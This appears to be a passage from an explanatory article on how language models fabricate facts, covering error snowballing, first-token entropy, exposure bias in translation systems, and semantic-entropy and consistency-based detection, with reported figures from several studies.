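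Raising the temperature to 0.9 lowered the error rates by less than two points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered them to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT, because the models worked through the problem before answering. Snowballing continued in the remaining errors, and GPT-4 rejected false claims from 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers when it saw those claims separately. Reasoning first can prevent a premature "No", but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a botanist's birth year.

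In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect remained among answers that contained both kinds of claim, which makes it less likely that differences in topic difficulty explain it.

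Chakrabarti's figures don't support a general claim that bigger models are less reliable, though he concludes that they are. On one set of questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model. For the largest, it rose more, from 11% to about 28%, but stayed far lower throughout.

He also intervened while the models were writing. Where a model disagreed sharply with a stronger reference model, he adjusted the next-token probabilities so that the disagreement varied less between tokens but kept the same average. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Adjusting only the text between one unsupported claim and the next still prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, which is good evidence that the tokens chosen after one mistake affect whether another follows. However, the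 adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge.

### The first fabricated token

A false statement usually spans several tokens, and the first largely determines most of the others. If a model has no information about where Brenda Johnston was born, it may spread probability over many cities. Once it has written "Port", "land" is nearly certain to follow.

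Snel and Oh (2025) measured this pattern in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using replies from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Annotators had marked the false or unsupported passages, whose median length was six to eight tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a marked passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5.

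High entropy at the first token means that a different random draw could easily have produced a different statement, though the alternatives could all have been wrong cities too. Low entropy at the later tokens isn't proof that the model has evidence for the claim, because it may mean only that the model can finish the word or phrase it has started. A detector that averages uncertainty over the whole reply can therefore dilute the most useful signal, the entropy at the first token. Snel and Oh found that even this signal varied widely between replies.

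### Exposure bias and distribution shift

Standard pretraining never requires a model to continue its own mistakes. For each token $y_t$ in a human-written text, training minimizes

$$-\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is any other input, such as a sentence to translate, and $y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}$ are the human author's words. In use, those earlier words are the model's own. This mismatch, exposure bias, is itself a distribution shift: after a bad token, the model has to continue a kind of text that it rarely or never met in training.

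Wang and Sennrich traced the effect word by word in their medical translation systems by comparing the probabilities that a system gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences. When the source sentence was not medical, the system gave the correct translation clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar. A system that started wrongly could therefore go on to fabricate the whole sentence with little further loss of probability. Given a German sentence meaning "So hearken not to those who deny", the system wrote "Do not drive or use machines."

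With medical sources, the system gave the correct opening a much higher probability than the random one, so it seldom produced the random one. The unfamiliar source made a wrong opening more likely, and the system then continued from it because it relied on its own words. In this setting, the decoding and distribution-shift explanations describe two parts of one process.

Wang and Sennrich also varied how they searched for a probable translation. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step instead of one, so it can find a more probable complete translation. The table shows what share of translations outside the medical domain were hallucinated, with and without the further training on whole translations.

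| Training | One candidate (greedy) | Four candidates | Fifty candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Standard, then whole translations | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Searching more extensively for probable output produced more hallucinations. This is strong evidence against attributing them to unlucky sampling, because the systems assigned high probabilities to fluent nonsense. Most of the hallucinations remained after further training, so exposure bias probably accounts for only part of the effect.

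Zhang and colleagues think exposure bias probably causes snowballing in chatbots too, but there is a simpler explanation. In human writing, a justification usually agrees with the answer before it. A model that has learned this pattern will defend a false "No" even if the text so far resembles its training data. And GPT-4 still snowballed after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on replies it has written itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same false statement in a passage written by a person and in one written by the model, then compare how often the model builds on it.

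### Detecting fabrication from disagreement between samples

Random sampling can also help to reveal fabrications. If a model spreads its probability over many birthdays, one reply hides the spread, but ten replies will probably give ten different dates. Semantic entropy turns this disagreement into a score. Researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

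$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. If each sample counts equally, ten answers with one meaning score 0, a split of seven to three scores 0.61, and ten different answers score 2.30. A high score suggests that the model's choice was arbitrary.

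The score can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers name Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's developers, made the same point in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the method and warned that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

The result also depends on how researchers draw the samples. Simhi and colleagues found that semantic entropy classed more of Mistral's errors as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as one would expect if a lower temperature makes samples agree more. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones generally introduced variety into sets of answers that had all agreed, but did not consistently improve detection. Some of the added variety was unrelated to whether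 the original answer was false.

Snowballing also makes fabrications harder to detect with semantic entropy. In Chakrabarti's long answers, entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for those that began a run, although the later claims were nearly four times as common. The earlier false claim probably narrows what can plausibly come next, so the samples agree with one another.

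A model that doesn't know an answer can still be made to abstain if its samples disagree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested compares two answers. Two randomly guessed birthdays would match only about once in 365 attempts, so the check would nearly always replace them with "I don't know". But if a model names the same wrong city 95% of the time, two independent answers will both name it, and pass the check, about 90% of the time.
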